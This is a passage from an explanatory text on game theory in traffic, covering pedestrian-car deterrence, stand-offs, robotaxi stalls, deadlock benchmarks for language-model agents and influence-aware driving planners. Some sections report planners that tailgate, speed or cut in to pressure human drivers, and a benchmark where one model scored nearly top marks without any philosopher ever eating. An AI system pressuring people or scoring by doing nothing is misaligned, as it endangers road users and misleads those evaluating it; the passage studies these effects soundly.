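Researchers have tried to estimate the two parameters by watching people play. *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles* (Camara, Romano and Markkula, 2018) began with a board-game version. In later experiments, pairs of people walked towards a crossing point while a laser scanner tracked them. Camara and Fox report that only 11% of the walkers' actions departed from the best-fitting version of the model. But in both the board game and the walking experiments, people seemed to value saving time more than avoiding a collision, probably because the room was safe and they treated the task as a competition.

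Camara, Dickinson and Fox then used virtual reality, where a car could appear to hit participants without hurting them. Their three experiments had 11, 9 and 6 participants, and some people took part in more than one. In the first two, the car approached at 30 kilometres an hour and never slowed below 15. Participants crossed ahead of it in 18 of 185 trials. In the third, the vehicle was smaller and could slow to 4 kilometres an hour, and participants crossed ahead of it in 30 of 88 trials. The researchers attribute the increase to the lower speed, but they had also changed the vehicle's appearance and replaced the road with a path in a park.

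For all three experiments, the best fit gave a collision penalty of 330 and a value of time of zero. Taken literally, this means that people would never take any risk to save time, so no threat would be needed to stop them exploiting a car. The researchers caution that they could not estimate the collision penalty precisely from the data. An earlier paper, *Towards game theoretic AV controllers* (Camara, Dickinson and colleagues, 2019), apparently describes the same first experiment, with 11 people and 55 interactions, but reports nine crossings instead of six and a collision penalty only 7.5 times the value of one 0.02-second turn. These estimates vary too much for an engineer to safely use them to set how much collision risk a car should accept.

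Soni and Fox's experiment with a real vehicle produced 572 observations of contested priority, and the pedestrian eventually won in 57% of them. The model correctly predicts that people yield more often as they get closer, but it predicts that about half will yield within a metre of the crossing point, where almost everyone did. People who simply slow down when something gets close would likely produce the same overall pattern, so it is weak evidence that the pedestrians were working out an equilibrium. The vehicle acted as if a collision were as bad as a 100-second delay, while the best fit for the pedestrians was 3 seconds.

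### Discomfort in place of collision

Camara and Fox say it is undesirable and unethical to deliberately provoke an occasional crash. They propose replacing this rare, terrible harm with a frequent, minor one, preferably the discomfort people feel when something enters their personal space. The anthropologist Edward Hall put that space at between 0.45 and 1.2 metres around the body. In the simple game, this would be like lowering C from 1,000 to 20. Each side would go a third of the time instead of once in 125 rounds, and the worst outcome would be an unpleasantly close encounter.

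A small penalty doesn't deter everyone. If a close encounter bothers a pedestrian less than the 4 seconds she loses by yielding, she will cross whatever the car does. Deterrence also fails if the pedestrian is looking at her phone or is a small child who doesn't understand what the car is doing.

The physics creates a further difficulty. Camara and Fox calculate the distance a vehicle needs to stop as

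d = vt + v² / 2μg

where v is its speed, t its reaction time, μ the grip of its tyres and g the acceleration due to gravity. With a reaction time of half a second and μ at 0.7, a car travelling at 30 kilometres an hour needs about 9 metres. It can't come within 1.2 metres of someone in its path at that speed and still stop for her. To do so, it would have to be moving at less than about 7 kilometres an hour. Discomfort might therefore work for a delivery robot on a pavement or a car creeping through a crowd, but not for a car at ordinary street speeds.

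The same calculation gives what Camara and Fox call the *trust zone*, in which the car can still stop but the pedestrian can no longer get out of the way in time. For a car 1.8 metres wide, and a pedestrian who takes a second to react and walks at 1.4 metres a second, the zone runs from about 9 to 19 metres. If the car keeps coming through this zone to make her yield, her safety depends on its brakes and sensors.

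Camara and Fox also mention horns, jets of water and screens that draw attention to antisocial pedestrians. They acknowledge that it is unclear whether deliberately penalising the public, even slightly, is legal, and that a programmed collision might count as premeditated. Whether a company may treat people this way is also a moral question. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* looks for punishments that deter bad behaviour with the least disadvantage to the car imposing them. It assumes repeated encounters, so that the other party has something to lose in future ones, whereas a pedestrian may never meet the same car again.

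### Winning by being unable to yield

A threat works only if the other side believes it. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party can gain by visibly giving up its freedom to back down. The usual illustration is a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out the window. In the table above, a car that can't yield leaves the pedestrian a choice between losing 4 seconds and losing 1,000, so she yields.

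Commitments of this kind also arise without any plan. *Arusha Perpetual Chicken*, an essay on traffic in the Tanzanian city, points out that the faster of two vehicles is the first to become unable to avoid a collision, so the slower one has to swerve. A pedestrian can commit herself by stepping out without looking at the car. If the car always brakes, she risks very little, and the company behind it can't credibly threaten to run her over. Millard-Ball remarks that a good way to win at chicken is to behave like a sociopath who would rather die than lose, which automated cars can't do.

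A commitment works only if the other side sees it in time to respond. A pedestrian can't inspect a car's software, and if she hasn't noticed the car, its inability to yield only makes a collision more likely. Even a visible commitment fails if both sides make one at the same moment, because neither can then avoid the crash. Bargainers run the same risk when each publicly rules out a concession. Choosing whether to commit is itself a game of chicken with the same stakes, so commitment only moves the contest to an earlier stage. If two companies each programmed their cars never to give way, expecting everyone else to adapt, those cars would crash whenever they reached a junction together.

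## Stand-offs and the signals that end them

Two cars that always give way won't collide, but they may get stuck. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 video of two Waymos at a narrow passage, each trying to yield to the other. Yielding works well when the other driver is a human who takes the initiative, but neither car moves if both yield.

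### How considerate parties get stuck

Suppose the two cars run identical software, and each sees a mirror image of what the other sees. The software chooses an action from what the car observes, so both cars choose the same action. Afterwards their views are still mirror images, so they choose alike again. Better sensors or longer planning won't help if both cars have them. The cars need a tie-breaker, which is anything that makes one act differently from the other.

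Real scenes are never perfectly symmetrical, but a small difference ends a stand-off only if both cars can detect it and apply the same rule to it. If two cars arrive a tenth of a second apart and each goes only when it is clearly first, both will wait because the gap is too small.

In a *still stand-off*, which computer scientists call a deadlock, nobody moves. People who meet in a corridor often get stuck in a *corridor shuffle* instead, where both step to the same side, notice, and step back across. Computer scientists call this a livelock. A cure for one can cause the other. For example, if two cars are waiting for each other and both set off after exactly five seconds, each will brake when the other moves, then wait another five seconds.

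### Conventions and coin tosses

A convention such as right of way gives different instructions to parties who are otherwise in the same position. At an American four-way stop, if two cars arrive together, the driver on the left yields to the one on the right. The rule doesn't help two cars facing each other at a narrow passage, because neither is on the other's right. If four cars arrive together, each has another on its right, so under the rule all four should wait.

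*SyncPlan* (2026), which coordinates teams of language-model agents, looks for such loops by drawing an arrow from each agent to the one it is waiting for. If the arrows form a closed loop, no agent in it can proceed. A central coordinator then makes a new plan, but cars from rival companies have no such coordinator.

Parties without a convention can leave the choice to chance. If each moves with probability p in each round, exactly one moves with probability 2p(1 − p). At p = 1/2, that happens in half of all rounds, so a stand-off lasts two rounds on average. Both parties move at once in a quarter of rounds, which hardly matters in a corridor, where a clash calls only for an apology, but does matter on a road. In the mixed equilibrium of chicken, each side went only 0.8% of the time. At that rate, it takes about 63 rounds on average before exactly one goes, and one stand-off in 250 ends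 in a crash instead. If each round of waiting adds a delay of 8 seconds, as it did in that game, the average wait is more than eight minutes.

Cars can reduce the harm from a clash by making the first move small. Suppose each car waits for a random time between 0 and 4 seconds, then rolls forward 20 centimetres unless it has already seen the other car roll. If a car needs half a second to notice the other's movement, both will roll in about 23% of attempts, then stop and try again. In the other 77%, only one car rolls, and it goes first.

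### Turning a small difference into a choice

Another approach amplifies whatever slight asymmetry exists. Cathcart, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Proactive Opinion-Driven Robot Navigation around Human Movers*, gave a robot an "opinion" z about which side to pass a person on. Positive values mean left, negative values mean right, and zero means undecided. The opinion changes at the rate

dz/dt = −d × z + u × tanh(α × z + γ × h + b)

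The term −d × z pulls the opinion back towards zero. The function tanh limits the sum of the influences inside the brackets to between −1 and 1. These influences are the robot's current opinion z (weighted by α), the person's heading h (weighted by γ), and any built-in bias b. The factor u is the robot's attention, which rises as someone approaches.

Suppose a woman walks straight at an unbiased robot, so h and b are both zero. For small opinions, tanh(αz) is almost equal to αz, and the equation becomes

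dz/dt ≈ (αu − d) × z

If the robot's attention u is below d/α, a small opinion favoring one side fades away and the robot keeps heading straight for her. Above d/α, the opinion grows exponentially until the robot firmly prefers that side. The head-on trials used d = 0.5 and α = 0.1, so the critical level of attention is 5. At an attention of 10, a small opinion doubles about every 1.4 seconds. An opinion of exactly zero would stay at zero, but noise in the robot's sensors soon pushes it to one side.

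Cathcart and colleagues ran 90 trials in which a robot and a person started 6.1 metres apart and headed straight for each other's starting point. They told the person to walk straight, bear left or bear right. A robot with no bias toward either side always broke the deadlock, and when the person walked straight, it went left about as often as right. When the robot's bias conflicted with the person's direction, it started the wrong way, then switched to match. The researchers also compared turns of up to 45 degrees away from the robot's goal with turns of up to 30 degrees. The sharper turns lengthened the robot's path by at least 4% on average but generally left more room between robot and person.

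These trials couldn't produce a corridor shuffle, because the person had a course to keep. They also barely tested the trigger, because at 6.1 metres the formula for attention already gives a target value of about 134, far above the critical value of 5. The mathematics guarantees that the robot will choose a side, but not that it will turn sharply enough to get out of the way. *Socially-Aware Opinion-Based Navigation with Oval Limit Cycles* (2024) keeps the opinion equation but adds a repulsive field around each person to prevent collisions.

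Passing on the left or right also requires space on both sides. At a one-lane gap, one party has to go while the other waits. A negative γ would in principle lead them to make such opposite choices, but Cathcart and colleagues tested only the choice of side.

### Showing what one will do

A stand-off need not start if one party reveals its plan early enough. Anca Dragan and colleagues distinguished two properties of robot motion in 2013. Motion is *predictable* if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, which usually means the shortest path. It is *legible* if an observer who doesn't know the goal can work it out quickly. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the usual measure of legibility, which in separate time steps is

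Legibility = Σ P(true goal | motion up to t) × f(t) / Σ f(t)

P is the probability an observer would assign to the true goal after watching the motion so far, and f(t) is a weight that is larger for earlier moments. Suppose a robot arm takes four seconds to reach for one of two neighbouring cups, and the weights for those seconds are 4, 3, 2 and 1. If the arm moves in a straight line, the observer's probabilities might be 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, which gives a legibility of 0.56. If it first swings out to the side of the correct cup, the probabilities might be 0.7, 0.9, 0.95 and 1, which gives 0.84.

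According to *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), earlier experiments confirmed that legible motion conveys a robot's intent better and can make people feel safer. But a very exaggerated movement may puzzle people. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) advises a robot to yield explicitly or ask for clarification when its movement can't resolve an ambiguity. Yielding doesn't help, though, if the other party also yields.

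A car can show that it is yielding by braking early. At 30 kilometres an hour, a car that brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared needs about 14 metres to stop, and one that brakes at 1 needs about 35. The gentler braking brings the car to the same stopping point 2.5 seconds later, but the pedestrian can see it slowing 2.5 seconds sooner. If she crosses promptly, the car may not have to stop at all. This fits the findings that Wang and colleagues collected on slower approaches, and the hesitation that *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior* describes in front of automated cars that held a smooth speed.

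Inching forward has the opposite meaning. Fortune (2015) described a slow creep at a stop sign as a signal to other drivers. Google's cars didn't give this signal because their software made them stop completely. A car that creeps and then brakes gives both signals, so the people around it can't tell whether to go.

People often resolve stand-offs by eye contact, according to John Lee, an engineering professor at the University of Wisconsin, cited in MPR News' *Driverless cars not smart enough to handle dumb humans* (2015). One possible substitute is an external display on the car, such as a lit strip or a written message. A display can help if its message matches what the car is doing and the pedestrian understands it. But if two cars both display "after you", the stand-off continues. A message such as "I will go in three seconds" could end it.

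A signal works only if both sides give it the same meaning. In some places drivers flash their headlights to let another driver go, and in others to warn them to stay back. Hayler and colleagues found the same problem in a game for two language models. One player sees either a cat or a dog and can switch on a light for the other, who then guesses the animal. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The first player can instead give up 5 points to remove the wall between them and let the other look. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean "cat", but GPT-5.2 treated "dog" as the natural meaning. Pairs of different models averaged well below the 5 points they could have guaranteed by removing the wall.

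Robots can also end a stand-off by talking. In *GameChat* (2025), simulated robots with different errands, such as going to a hospital or a grocery shop, use language models to agree who goes first. If they can't agree, they fall back on a game-theoretic strategy. A dishonest agent could exploit this approach because language models tend to be honest and helpful.

### What has stopped driverless cars

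Only some robotaxi stalls come from mutual waiting, though journalists often describe any stationary robotaxi as confused or stuck. The best-known early stall, which did not come from mutual waiting, happened in a 2009 test at a four-way stop. Richtel and Dougherty (2015) described it in *Google's Driverless Cars Run into Problem*, a New York Times article. In the passage that The Week quotes, the Google car kept waiting for human drivers to stop completely and let it go, while they kept inching forward. Only the car was stuck, because it was waiting for a sign of yielding that the drivers had no reason to give.

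A cyclist's account in The Robot Report is a better example of mutual waiting. The cyclist was balancing on a stopped bike while a Google car tried to cross an intersection. Each time the car inched forward, the cyclist shifted weight to stay upright, and the car stopped again. This happened three times before the car went. The car apparently treated these balancing movements as the start of a crossing. The cyclist still reported feeling safer than with a human driver.

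The stalls in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 had a different cause. A power cut knocked out traffic signals and mobile networks, and Waymo's cars blocked streets, as Axios reported in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but confirmation requests jumped and a backlog formed.

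A queue like this can grow quickly. In an invented example where staff can answer 10 requests a minute and 15 arrive, 100 cars will be waiting after 20 minutes, and the next one will wait about 10 minutes for an answer. The account of the backlog is the company's own. If that account is right, making the cars better at negotiating with other drivers would have helped only as much as it reduced their requests for help. According to Smart Cities Dive, Waymo responded with a software update that gives its cars more context about regional power cuts.

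Some of the robotaxis then blocked one another. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first. This is hard if remote staff treat each car as a separate problem, because the car that signals for help may be stuck behind another that has to move first.

On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in San Francisco again, in traffic leaving the fireworks near the Golden Gate Bridge. Some ran out of battery power and had to wait for a tow, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reported that they blocked traffic for hours. The cars were held up by an ordinary traffic jam and, in some cases, by dead batteries, rather than by courtesy to other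 drivers.

A stall in Austin that November looked more like a stand-off. Alvarez (2026) reported in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* that a Waymo turned right into the wrong lane and left a driverless Tesla stuck between it and another Waymo. The stall began with a wrong turn rather than excessive politeness, but cars from two companies still had to sort out which should move, with no driver in the Tesla to wave anyone through.

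Hesitating can also be the right thing to do. On 6 November 2026 a Waymo approached police cars that were holding back traffic on a Californian freeway while officers cleared debris. According to Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, the car edged towards an opening and hesitated, and the officers closed the gap. A car that hesitated less might have driven through the roadblock.

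### Language-model agents that block one another

Software agents can also get stuck when they share resources such as files or tools. Researchers test this with the *dining philosophers*, a puzzle the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra devised in the 1960s. Five philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and a philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left, nobody can eat until somebody puts one down.

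In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) put copies of one language model in all five seats. When the copies acted simultaneously without talking, they deadlocked in 25% of games with GPT-5.2, 55% with Claude Opus 4.5 and 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Players that chose at random deadlocked in 13%. The benchmark counts a deadlock as soon as every player holds one fork, even if one of them might have put theirs down on the next turn. With only 20 to 30 games per model, GPT-5.2's result is statistically indistinguishable from that of the random players.

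Taking turns solved the problem for most models, because each philosopher could see what the previous one had done. Claude Opus 4.5 still failed in 60% of games. In those games, about 36% of its actions were to wait, compared with 11% for Gemini, and the games often ran out of time without anyone holding two forks.

Much the same remedies worked for Gemini as for cars. A rule that even-numbered philosophers reach right first and odd-numbered ones reach left first eliminated deadlock in 20 games. So did telling each philosopher to delay its move at random. The rule produced 0.73 meals per time step, compared with 0.28 for random delays. Three rounds of messages before each move also eliminated deadlock, but one round barely helped, perhaps because all the philosophers announced their plans at once and none could revise them.

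Gemini also did better in a larger group, deadlocking in 10% of games with ten philosophers. This may be because a larger group is less likely to make the same choice by chance. If each player picks a side at random, five players all choose the same side one time in 16, and ten players do so one time in 512.

*LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) produces something closer to the corridor shuffle. The agents sit in a ring, and each must choose one of two colours, different from its neighbours'. If they all start with the same colour and switch to avoid a clash, they clash again. OpenAI's o3 escaped this cycle by adopting rules such as waiting a turn before switching, while GPT-4.1 Nano made almost no progress. A simple program that changed its colour with probability 0.3 got closer to the best arrangement than o3 did on all three sizes of ring, but o3 was better at keeping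 a good arrangement once it had found one.

Labelling the agents isn't enough to end a stand-off. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked two copies of a model to collect coloured balls, which they could take only by choosing different ones. When the researchers turned off the randomness in the model's output and called one copy "Leader" and the other "Follower", the pair completed no games. The labels didn't specify which balls each copy should take. The researchers then had each agent use the task and its label to work out how to divide the work. Across their full benchmark, this method succeeded in 99.6% of games, compared with 71.1% for agents that predicted each other's moves.

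Predicting a copy of oneself is hard because the copy is making the same prediction. When the agents had to choose different balls, they predicted each other correctly only about 30% of the time. Trying to predict still helped, because a wrong guess could also lead them to choose different balls. This may be why telling Gemini to think about the other philosophers cut its deadlocks to 5% in *DPBench*.

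Some newer models handle these ties better. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models in single-round games against copies of themselves. Several smaller open-weight models came close to the worst possible result in games that rewarded choosing differently, while Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna scored above the equilibrium benchmark in nearly every type of two-player game, including chicken. But Hayler and colleagues found no reliable link between a model's general ability and how well it coordinates with strangers. When they gave agents a short shared instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions, the agents consistently took the safe 5 points in the cat-and-dog game but were too cautious in games where they needed to form a convention as they played.

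An agent can also avoid deadlock without achieving anything. *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) reports on a version with newer models in which the philosophers took turns in a random order. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 deadlocked in 10% of games and GPT-5.4 in 53%. Mistral-Small 24B deadlocked in only 17%, but none of its philosophers ever ate. Its average score was 0.83, nearly as high as Claude's 0.87, because the scoring gave a full point for avoiding deadlock and at most half a point for meals.

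## Planning on how others will respond

When a car edges forward to end a stand-off, the move is based on a prediction of how the other driver will respond. *Influence-aware planning* makes that prediction explicit. It uses a response model to predict how the other agent will react to each possible plan, then chooses the plan with the best predicted outcome. A lot of later work on driving builds on or criticises the version in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016).

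### The driver's best reply

Write r for the steering and acceleration the car plans over the next few moments, h for the driver's, and x for the present positions and speeds of both vehicles. Each side has a reward, a score that rises with progress and falls with danger. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, sets out two problems, one nested inside the other:

h*(r) = the h that maximises R_driver(x, r, h)

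r* = the r that maximises R_car(x, r, h*(r))

In the first line, the car predicts the driver's best response to any plan it might adopt. In the second, it chooses a plan given that prediction. This is a leader-follower game with the car as leader, so the driver takes the car's plan as fixed and doesn't try to influence it. Sadigh also assumes that the driver can tell what the car will do for the whole planning period, and defends this assumption on the ground that the period is short.

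*Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) gives three reasons for not solving the full game, in which both sides reason strategically. The computation is intractable. When the two sides want different things, there are many equilibria, and the planner can't tell which one the person has in mind. And people don't make everyday decisions by solving games.

The planner still needs R_driver, which Sadigh writes as a weighted sum of five features: distance from the road's edges, distance from the middle of the lane, speed, heading and closeness to the other car. The weights come from *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers the reward that would explain observed behaviour. Sadigh assumes that a driver's probability of choosing a manoeuvre rises exponentially with its reward, then finds the weights that make the recorded driving most probable. The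 recordings came from one person driving in a simulator among automated cars on preset routes. Those cars never adjusted to the driver, so the data contain no mutual adjustment.

### One planning cycle

1. The car measures the positions and speeds of both vehicles.
2. It takes a candidate plan, such as drifting half a metre towards the next lane.
3. It computes the driver's best reply to that plan.
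4. It scores the result with R_car and works out how a small change to the plan would change the score.
5. It adjusts the plan and repeats steps 3 and 4 until the score stops improving.
6. It carries out the first step of the plan, observes what the driver does, and starts again.

The fourth step is where influence enters. A change in the plan affects the car's score directly, and also through the driver's reply:

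dR_car/dr = ∂R_car/∂r + (∂R_car/∂h) × (∂h*/∂r)

The last factor is how much her reply shifts when the plan shifts. At her best reply, a small change in h no longer improves her reward, and from that condition Sadigh derives

∂h*/∂r = −(∂²R_driver/∂h²)⁻¹ × ∂²R_driver/∂h∂r

As an invented example, let h be her speed in metres per second and r the distance in metres that the car has moved into her lane. Suppose R_driver = −(h − 30)² − 4rh, so she likes to drive at 30 but dislikes speed more the further the car moves into her lane. The formula gives −(−2)⁻¹ × (−4) = −2, so the planner predicts that she will slow by 2 metres per second for each metre the car moves over. If she is looking at her phone, she will not slow at all, and the calculation would not show this.

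The method runs in close to real time because it improves one plan step by step instead of comparing all possible plans. As a result, it may settle on a plan that is better than similar plans but not the best overall.

Re-planning makes up for some bad predictions. Dragan reports an online experiment in which 234 people solved route-finding puzzles with a simulated robot. The robot assumed that its partner would follow the best plan for the team, which people often didn't do. Teams still finished significantly faster when the robot made a new plan after each of the person's moves than when it kept its original plan. But the robot and the person had the same goal, and a wrong prediction only slowed them down.

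### What the cars did

In simulation, the planner of Sadigh and colleagues merged ahead of a driver to make her slow down, and straddled two lanes to push her into a third. At an intersection it backed up slightly, which made it safer for her to go first. Nobody had programmed these manoeuvres, but in most cases the researchers had specified the intended effect on the driver. For example, the car backed up because its reward was higher if she crossed first. Merging ahead also appeared when the car only had to reach its destination quickly. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) describes a later version that was also rewarded for learning about the driver, and that inched forward at an intersection.

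Sadigh tested the first three behaviours on ten people with at least two years' driving experience. They drove with a steering wheel and pedals in a simulator that showed the road from above. The car's reward covered only safety and its own progress in the control condition, and the other condition added a term for the intended effect, such as a penalty that grew with the square of the person's speed.

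All three effects appeared, each with a p-value below 0.0001. People drove more slowly when the car aimed to slow them (F(1, 160) = 228.54), moved left or right as intended (F(2, 227) = 55.58), and went through the intersection first more often (χ²(1, 129) = 106.41). But they followed the intended course less closely than a simulated driver that matched the model exactly.

The study shows that such a car can influence how people drive. It is weaker evidence that the car drives better, because the car had different goals in the two conditions. Dragan's summary describes a comparison with a car that treats people as obstacles, which isn't quite the comparison Sadigh reports. The study also took place in a simulator, where crashes couldn't hurt anyone, with only one human driver on the road at a time.

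### Plans that fit each other

A planner need not cast its own car as leader. It can look for a Nash equilibrium between whole trajectories, a pair (r*, h*) that satisfies

R_car(r*, h*) ≥ R_car(r, h*) for every r, and R_driver(r*, h*) ≥ R_driver(r*, h) for every h

When neither side leads, a planner can look for a pair of plans in which each is the best reply to the other. *An Efficient Game-Theoretic Planner for Automated Lane Merging* (Zhang, Han and Grammatico, 2023) reports that methods that search for such pairs find only local equilibria, and that the result can depend heavily on the starting guess. For example, the search may well keep the order it starts with, whether the car is ahead of the driver or behind.

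Zhang and colleagues reduce the problem to a table. The car can choose among several gaps and sequences of lane changes, and the surrounding drivers, treated as one group, either assert themselves or yield. The planner simulates every combination, scores it for both sides and finds the equilibria. The number of sequences grows exponentially with their length, so the planner discards any that a normal driver wouldn't consider. If several equilibria remain, it picks the one with the lowest total cost. If none exists, it plans as a follower.

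Choosing the equilibrium that is best for the drivers combined is sensible, but the other driver hasn't agreed to it and may have settled on a different one, as in the game of chicken.

One way to predict her choice is to estimate how much she cares about other people's delays. Psychologists call this *social value orientation*, and Schwarting and colleagues applied it to self-driving cars in 2019. It treats a driver as maximising

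cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × other's reward

A driver with an angle φ of 0° cares only about herself, and one with an angle of 45° gives both sides equal weight. Suppose letting a car merge delays her by 2 seconds and saves its passengers 6. Making room is worthwhile to her if 6 sin φ exceeds 2 cos φ, which happens above about 18°. If she makes room, the planner assigns more probability to larger angles.

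Seferlis (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Intention-Aware Planning For Autonomous Vehicles*, combined this estimate with a Nash planner. In simulated merges and intersections, the average error in predicting other drivers' paths approached zero. However, the simulated drivers had exactly the kind of angles the planner was estimating, which made the test easier. A real driver may leave a gap because she is cautious or distracted, and a planner that attributes the gap to generosity will predict more generosity from her. Estimating angles also adds computation, since each combination of angles defines a different game. Ten possible angles for each of four drivers would give 10,000 games, so Seferlis uses an approximation.

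### People who think only a few steps ahead

Equilibrium models assume that both sides reason without limit, while *level-k* models assume that people stop after a few rounds of reasoning. A level-0 driver doesn't consider others and might, for example, keep going. A level-1 driver chooses her best reply to a level-0 driver, a level-2 driver chooses her best reply to a level-1 driver, and so on.

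In the earlier game of chicken, a level-1 driver yields to the driver who keeps going. A level-2 driver expects the other driver to yield, so she goes. A level-3 driver yields, as a level-1 driver does. Nobody has a fixed role as leader, but a planner that misjudges a driver's level by one will predict the opposite of what she does.

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Anytime Game-Theoretic Planning with Active Reasoning About Humans' Latent States*, add the chance of mistakes. In their model, the probability that a person chooses action a is

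P(a) = exp(λ × Q(a)) / Σ exp(λ × Q(a′))

Q(a) is the total reward she expects from action a against someone one level below her, and the sum runs over all her options. λ measures how reliably she picks the better option. If one of two actions is worth 2 points more than the other, she picks it 88% of the time at λ = 1 and 65% of the time at λ = 0.3. Her level and her λ make up her type, and the car updates its belief about both as it watches her.

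Tian and colleagues compute a policy for every level and several values of λ in advance, which takes a lot of memory. In *Game Theoretic Decision Making by Actively Learning Human Intentions*, Dai, Bae and Isele (2023) store only the Q values and compute the rest while driving. Their planner samples possible futures until its time runs out, then takes the best action it has found. To keep the search manageable, it models at most two nearby drivers as strategic opponents and assumes that everyone else holds a constant speed, which would be wrong if a third car braked.

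People can also be short-sighted about their own comfort. Dragan describes a robot handing a mug to someone who has to put it on a shelf. The person tends to grip it in whatever way is easiest at that moment, even if they then have to twist their arm to set it down. A robot that predicts this can hold the mug so that the easiest grip is also a good one for the shelf. The robot leads in the same mathematical sense as a car that cuts in, but to the person's benefit.

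### Looking further ahead

Short plans miss manoeuvres that pay off only later, while long ones need too much computation. Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, divide the work between two levels. A *strategic* game looks five seconds ahead in half-second steps with a crude model of how cars move. A *tactical* planner looks half a second ahead with a detailed one. The tactical planner maximises

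the car's reward over the next half-second + V(situation at the end of it)

where V is the value of that situation in the strategic game. Half a second of pulling out to overtake may earn the car nothing in itself, but V is higher there because the road ahead is clear.

In the strategic game, the car leads only one step at a time. The driver responds to the car's current action, with the same kind of random error as in the level-k models, and then both face a new situation. So the driver no longer has to know the car's plan several seconds in advance.

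Solving this game means computing a value for every cell of a grid. With three quantities to track, the grid had 101 × 17 × 43 cells, or about 74,000. Letting the driver change lanes added a fourth quantity and increased the grid to about 227,000 cells, even with coarser spacing. Fully describing both vehicles takes eight quantities, which at 20 values each would require 25.6 billion cells. Fisac and colleagues computed the values beforehand, so the car only had to look them up, but each kind of road needs its own table. The computation also grows exponentially with the number of vehicles, and they modelled only two.

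In simulations by Fisac and colleagues, a car using only the tactical planner stayed behind a slower driver, while a car using the two-level planner overtook her. One version of the two-level planner reached about 144 km/h, roughly 18 km/h above its target speed. Another first drove up close behind her to press her to change lanes, which most people would call tailgating, and went around her only if she stayed in her lane. Fisac and colleagues rightly point out that solving the game needn't make a car aggressive, since its behaviour depends on what the designers reward. But a designer who leaves other drivers' comfort out of the reward will get a car that is skilled at pressuring them.

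### Persuading a driver to follow

Drivers sometimes begin by claiming priority and then think better of it. In He, Dong and Li (2025), *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model*, either party can be a leader or a follower, and both can claim the same role. A follower picks the plan with the best worst case:

follower's plan = the f that maximises the minimum, over every leader's plan l, of R_follower(l, f)

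A leader assumes that the other party will follow and plans accordingly. The car and the driver each estimate whether the other is leading or following. If the driver concludes that the car is leading, she switches to following with probability p, which measures how open she is to persuasion.

The planner looks five seconds ahead and follows four branches, one for each combination of the driver's role now and her role after she sees the car's next move. A plan that makes the car look like a leader raises the probability of the branches in which she yields. The search takes little compute because the car chooses among only 11 speed profiles.

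He and colleagues simulated an intersection 1,000 times for each setting. When the driver started as a leader and the car used the plain leader-follower model, the car never went first. With the persuasive planner, it went first in 87.8% of runs. Even when p was 0.3 and the planner wrongly put it at 1, the car went first in 78.1% of runs. No run ended in a collision. But the driver in every run was a program that watched the car and revised its view of the car, so the experiment didn't test people who can't be persuaded.

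### When the other driver hasn't seen the car

All of these planners can create danger by relying on a predicted response that doesn't come. For example, a car might pull in front of someone because its model predicts that she will brake, when she hasn't seen the car. A planner that treated her as a moving obstacle would have waited for a larger gap.

The earlier crossing example shows which actions are most exposed to this error. Creeping is better than stopping unless the chance that the pedestrian steps out exceeds 0.4, twice the response model's estimate. Suppose that some pedestrians haven't noticed the car, and that half of them step out whatever it does. These unaware pedestrians would have to make up two-thirds of all pedestrians before the chance reached 0.4.

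The choice to go is far more sensitive to errors in the model. Going beat creeping only when the modeled chance of the pedestrian stepping out was 0.3%, and creeping is better again if more than about one pedestrian in 500 hasn't noticed the car. A set of recordings could easily contain too few such pedestrians for anyone to notice that the model had left them out.

In simulations, Fisac and colleagues gave their tactical planner an influence term, the part of the calculation that accounts for the driver's response. The car then tried to merge before it had passed the driver, and the two cars collided. The researchers removed the term, which also saved computation. In another test, a planner with a two-second horizon came up behind a driver who held a steady 24 metres per second. It kept predicting that she would speed up out of its way, and had to brake abruptly when she didn't. Sadigh also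 reports that in later experiments the car sometimes came dangerously close to the human's vehicle or hit it, and attributes this to a reward that was too simple.

### Safeguards and the time they cost

A planner can rely less on its model when predictions fail. In the formula with λ, it does this by shifting probability towards a lower value each time the driver does something unlikely under the model. Suppose the planner starts with a 90% probability that λ is 1 and a 10% probability that it is 0.3, and the driver keeps choosing the action worth 2 points less. After two such choices the two values are about equally likely, and after three the lower value has a probability of about 75%. With one observation every half-second, three observations take 1.5 seconds. A car at 30 metres per second covers 45 metres in that time, so the correction may come too late for a merge that has already begun.

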